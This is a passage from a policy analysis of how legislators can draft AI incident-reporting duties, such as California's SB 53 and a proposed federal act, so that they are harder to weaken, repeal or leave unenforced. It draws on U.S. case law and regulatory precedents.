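European legislators need to watch for delegated acts, because blocking one is much easier than reversing it. South Korea's National Assembly has no early veto, but it can start work on a replacement without waiting for the government to propose one.

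Neither legislature has a similar veto over a decision not to enforce. Parliament could reject a higher threshold, but the Commission could still choose not to investigate anyone above the old one. In South Korea, the ministry could leave the decree unchanged and extend the deferral of fines. Companies that sell in both markets still have some reason to comply, since one government may enforce its rules even if the other does not. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that Korean industry expected European enforcement to have little effect in South Korea but considered preparation essential for companies expanding abroad.

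## Which drafting choices make a duty harder to weaken?

A legislature cannot make an ordinary statute permanent, because the next legislature can repeal it. Drafters can still decide which officials have the power to weaken a duty and how hard that is. The table shows which kinds of weakening each of eight common protections blocks.

| Protection | Repeal | Narrowing | Non-enforcement | Displacement |
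|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty and dates fixed in the statute | Blocks officials, not legislators | Blocks officials, not legislators | No | No |
| Tasks and deadlines that courts can enforce | No | No | Partly | No |
| Publication | No | No | Partly | No |
| Several independent enforcers | No | No | Yes, unless all of them give up | No |
| Private lawsuits | No | No | Partly | No |
| Independent audits | No | No | Partly | No |
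| Protected funding | No | No | Partly | No |
| Severability clause | No | No | No | Limits the damage |

Most of these protections work against non-enforcement. None of them stops a legislature from changing its own law, or Congress from overriding a state's.

California's legislature cannot amend or repeal a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the voters approve or the initiative allows it. The 2020 privacy initiative lets legislators amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purposes. An AI reporting duty passed by initiative with the same limit would be much harder for the legislature to weaken than SB 53, though Congress could still preempt it.

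### Fixing the duty and its dates

Legislators can write a duty so that it takes effect without implementing regulations, as California's did by putting the threshold, definitions and 15-day deadline in SB 53 itself.

Another California law, SB 253, required large companies to start reporting their greenhouse-gas emissions in 2026 but let the California Air Resources Board choose the day. The board's regulation set a deadline of 10 August, along with annual fees and several key definitions, according to SCS Engineers (2026). ALL4's *June 2026 CARB California SB 253 Updates* (2026) reported that in June the board postponed the deadline to 10 November while it revised the regulation. The board could not have postponed the first reports until 2027 in the same way, because the statute fixed the year.

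### Tasks that a court can order

The word "shall" protects a duty only if a judge can tell exactly what an official has to do. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a U.S. Supreme Court case, conservation groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage federal land in Utah. A statute required the bureau to manage certain areas "so as not to impair" their suitability as wilderness. The groups sued under a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts compel action an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

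The justices unanimously ruled against the groups. They held that a court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to protect the land but could choose how, and the justices did not want judges to supervise its daily work.

The groups also pointed to a plan in which the bureau said it would monitor one area and close it if warranted. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as a statement of priorities that depended on funding and the bureau's other work. The Court added that enforcing such plans would lead the bureau to write vaguer ones. SB 53 gives companies the same incentive to be vague when they write their own safety frameworks.

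The Court cited, as an example of an enforceable duty, a 1996 statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations. A judge could order the commission to issue them promptly but could not dictate their content.

If an AI statute said that the Commerce Department "shall protect the public from frontier AI incidents", a judge would have no specific action to order under *Norton*. If the statute instead required the department to open a reporting system by 1 July 2028 and publish each report within 30 days, a judge could check whether it had met those deadlines. The FRONTIER Act allows the responsible official to write the rules for state enforcement, and it would be stronger if it required the official to write them by a set date. Even then, no judge could order the Justice Department to prosecute anyone, and officials could meet the deadline with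 poor rules.

Lawsuits over missed deadlines also take time. Congress can avoid some of that delay with a "hammer", a default rule that takes effect if an agency does nothing. In 1984 it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned burying untreated waste from certain dates if the agency had not acted. An AI statute could similarly require developers to send incident reports directly to state attorneys general if Commerce had no reporting system by the deadline.

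### Publication

Developers publish their SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, so the public can read them even if the state has no staff to do so, and others can keep copies that officials cannot delete.

Publication can also create a group of users who will defend a duty. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the 1980s, and the EPA puts the figures in a public database. In 2006 the agency let more factories file a shorter, less detailed form. States and groups that used the data objected, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. Publication did not prevent the change, and a new president and Congress made it easier to reverse.

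A full safety report may reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets companies redact what is necessary to prevent either. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Incident reports remain confidential. California officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but do not have to. If the Office of Emergency Services stopped acting on the reports, the public's only source of information would be the office's anonymised annual summary.

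### Several enforcers

A second enforcer helps most if it answers to different voters, receives the reports directly and can sue without the first enforcer's permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general would fully meet only the first condition, because federal officials would control their access to reports and could pause their lawsuits by suing first.

If California's attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, declines to seek a penalty under SB 53, a district attorney cannot seek one instead. Cities and counties also cannot impose their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, because SB 53 overrides any such local law adopted since 2025.

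A single enforcer makes it easier for companies to know how officials will interpret a duty. If fifty attorneys general can enforce it, a developer could face several readings of the word "incident". A precise definition in the statute reduces this problem, so adding enforcers is safer when legislators have settled the details themselves.

### Private lawsuits

Congress can also let private parties sue, but they still need standing in federal court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a class of 8,185 people sued a credit agency under a statute that allowed damages for wilful violations. The agency had flagged them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names matched names on a government list.

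The Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because the agency had sent their credit reports to other businesses. The majority compared the other 6,332 alerts to insulting letters left unsent in a desk drawer. It held that Congress can create a legal right but cannot let people sue in federal court over a violation that has not harmed them. It reasoned that private plaintiffs would otherwise take over the executive's choice of which violations to pursue.

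A member of the public therefore could not sue a developer in federal court merely for hiding an incident from an agency, even if Congress gave everyone the right to sue. Someone injured by the incident could sue, and someone facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm could seek a court order to prevent it.

A duty to publish reports would give more people a chance to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they could not get information about an organisation's political spending that they believed a statute entitled them to see. In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished that decision without overruling it, but added that a lack of information must have some adverse effect. A hospital that used a model without knowing about a recent incident would therefore have a better claim to standing than someone who wanted to read the reports out of curiosity.

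A company can sometimes defeat such a lawsuit by reporting late. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer filed years of overdue toxic chemical reports after an environmental group warned it would sue. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, partly because any penalties would go to the Treasury and would not repair the group's injury.

Congress could instead let private parties sue on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty, as it does for fraud against federal programmes. The Supreme Court has accepted that these plaintiffs have standing. But in 2023 it confirmed that the government can intervene in such a case and usually get it dismissed, so the method is unreliable under an administration that opposes the duty.

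A state could also let residents enforce an AI reporting duty in its own courts, as far as its constitution allowed. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules, as Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent. California's legislature did not let residents enforce SB 53's reporting duties, although employees can sue over retaliation. Private enforcement would lead some lawyers to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement, and it might make companies' reports less candid.

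### Audits, money and severability

An audit can reveal a breach that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice. Because the company pays the auditor, cutting an agency's budget does not stop the audit. But if only the company sees the results, an enforcer may never learn of the breach.

Under American securities law, if managers fail to deal with a serious illegal act that an auditor has found, the auditor must report it to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it does not, the auditor must send the commission its report. An AI law could require the same reports and also have them sent to state attorneys general. A company might still dismiss its auditor if it knew that nobody would enforce the audit requirement.

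Regulators need money to read reports and bring cases. California's SB 53 does not create a dedicated source of income for the office that receives incident reports. Another part of the law, on planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, does not take effect until legislators fund it. New York charges large developers fees, which give its office a steadier income if it can spend them without a new legislative vote.

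An agency can lose funding even when a statute protects it. The Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half, and the bureau's acting director refused to request money. An automatic transfer on a fixed date would have made the request unnecessary, but it would not have prevented the cut.

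Legislators use a severability clause to ask judges who strike down one part of a statute to keep the rest. SB 53 has such a clause, and also gives way to federal law only "to the extent that it is preempted". California courts generally respect these clauses if the remaining provisions make sense without the invalid one and the legislature would have wanted to keep them. If a court held that California could not make companies publish their safety frameworks, the duty to report incidents would probably survive, because it does not depend on the frameworks. But the ban on misleading statements about a framework would cover less.

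### How a federal standard can satisfy SB 53

SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. This takes three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in SB 53, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
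2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer counts as complying with SB 53's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

Because a guidance document is enough, California could turn a federal recommendation into an enforceable duty for any developer that chose to follow it.

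The FRONTIER Act could provide a binding federal standard for the office to designate. Suppose Congress passed it with floor preemption, California adopted a stricter reporting duty in the same section of SB 53, and the federal standard was still close enough to qualify. A developer could then report only to the Commerce Department instead of also reporting to California. If a later president stopped enforcing the federal duty, its text would still apply, and California could seek a penalty from a large developer that failed to report. But the state might not learn of the failure, because it would not receive the reports. The office could prevent this by designating only standards that give California a copy.

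Suppose federal officials then extended the deadline from 72 hours to 90 days. The federal standard would no longer be substantially equivalent, so the Office of Emergency Services "shall revoke" the standard's designation. Without a vote in the legislature, the developer would again have to report to California within the state's deadline.

SB 53 sets no deadline for revoking the designation. Until the office revoked it, a developer that met the weaker standard could argue that it was still complying with state law. The office might also struggle to judge a smaller change, such as a slightly narrower definition of an incident. A California court could more easily order revocation after a large change than after one that called for judgement.

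The office could reduce this risk by designating the federal text as it stood on a particular date, as California's greenhouse-gas rules do. Later federal amendments would then not change the developer's duty under California law. Alternatively, the legislature could make any designation end automatically when the federal text changes. Neither approach would stop Congress from preempting the state duty.

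### One duty, three drafts

Suppose the federal government wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It could draft the duty in three ways:

- **Executive order:** The president tells the Commerce Department to collect the reports, using its powers under an existing statute.
- **Statute with delegated details:** Congress requires the department to write reporting regulations, lets it set the threshold and exempt classes of developers, and makes it the only enforcer. The department chooses the 15-day deadline.
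- **Self-executing statute:** Congress fixes the threshold, definition, deadline and start date. Developers publish a summary of each incident and send the full report to the department and to state attorneys general, any of whom can sue.

| | Executive order | Statute with delegated details | Self-executing statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The president can do it in a day | Only Congress can repeal the statute, but the department can replace the 15-day deadline | Only Congress can do it |
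| Narrowing | The president can do it in a day | The department can do it, normally after public comment and subject to court review | Only Congress can do it |
| Non-enforcement | The department stops asking for reports | The department brings no cases, and nobody else can | States can still sue |
| Displacement | A conflicting federal statute overrides it | A later federal statute overrides it | A later federal statute overrides it |

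A president who opposes the duty takes office on 20 January 2029. On 1 March, a developer discovers an incident and must report it by 16 March.

Under the executive order, the president could have ended the duty on his first day, leaving the developer with no obligation to report. Under the statute that leaves the details to regulation, the duty would probably still apply on 16 March, because changing the regulation takes time. If the department announced that it would not impose penalties, the developer might risk not reporting, although a later administration could sue within the limitation period. By 2030 the department might have exempted the developer from reporting future incidents.

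Under the self-executing statute, a state attorney general could sue on 17 March, but someone outside the company would still have to find out about the incident, perhaps from an auditor or a whistleblower. If a state had enacted this draft instead, Congress could displace it.

### The case for flexibility

The self-executing statute would be the hardest to weaken, but also the hardest to correct. If its definition missed an event like the Hugging Face break-in, the department could not add it, whereas under the delegated version the department could add it by regulation.

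Computing thresholds can go out of date particularly quickly. Suppose better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using one-sixteenth as much:

10^26 ÷ 2^4 = 6.25 × 10^24 operations

The new model could be just as dangerous but fall outside the law. As computing gets cheaper, companies well behind the frontier might also cross the threshold. California's legislature recognised part of this problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be needed.

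Early rules may also be mistaken. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed to serious risks. This dilemma is a stronger argument against writing specific technical safeguards into a statute than against requiring companies to report information. An unnecessary incident report takes some staff time, but complying with an obsolete safeguard may waste far more money or even make a model less safe. Reports also help legislators discover which rules need changing. An analysis from Brookings, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology".

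There is also a democratic objection to making duties hard to weaken, but it is a better argument for making repeal easier than for letting presidents ignore statutes. Voters may elect a government because it promises less regulation, and they can fairly expect it to deliver. In the United States, a minority of senators can often protect a statute that most legislators no longer support. But voters also elect Congress, and a president who wants to end a duty can ask it to vote. Legislators who repeal a duty have to defend their decision publicly, which officials can often avoid by not enforcing it.

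#### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a duty expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. This gives them a reason to reconsider an old rule, but it also lets a few opponents end the duty by delaying its renewal. For example, a federal programme that made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorism expired in July 2023. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote.

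A sunset clause makes more sense for preemption of state laws, where delay in Congress restores duties instead of ending them.

#### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review lets officials examine a duty while it stays in force. California's Department of Technology must make annual recommendations on SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell, before training a model, whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

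The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A narrow federal definition could therefore lead the department to recommend covering fewer companies. The legislature would still have to approve the change, which protects the duty but also means that useful recommendations may have no effect.

#### Powers that work in one direction

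Congress can let an agency strengthen a standard but not weaken it, as it did for the energy efficiency of household appliances. The Clinton administration issued a stricter standard for air conditioners in its final days, and the Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court in New York held that the law did not allow this.

Lowering the computing threshold would usually strengthen an AI reporting duty, so using the FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold would usually weaken it. If the agency could only lower the threshold, it could help the law keep up with more efficient training, but it could not undo a reduction that turned out to cover too many harmless models.

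Congress could not fully copy the EU system, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a change to the threshold. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself.

Congress could instead let an agency lower the threshold through ordinary rulemaking, but require a new statute to raise it. Congress could also guarantee a vote on that statute within a fixed number of days and let a simple majority decide, so that a minority of senators couldn't block it.
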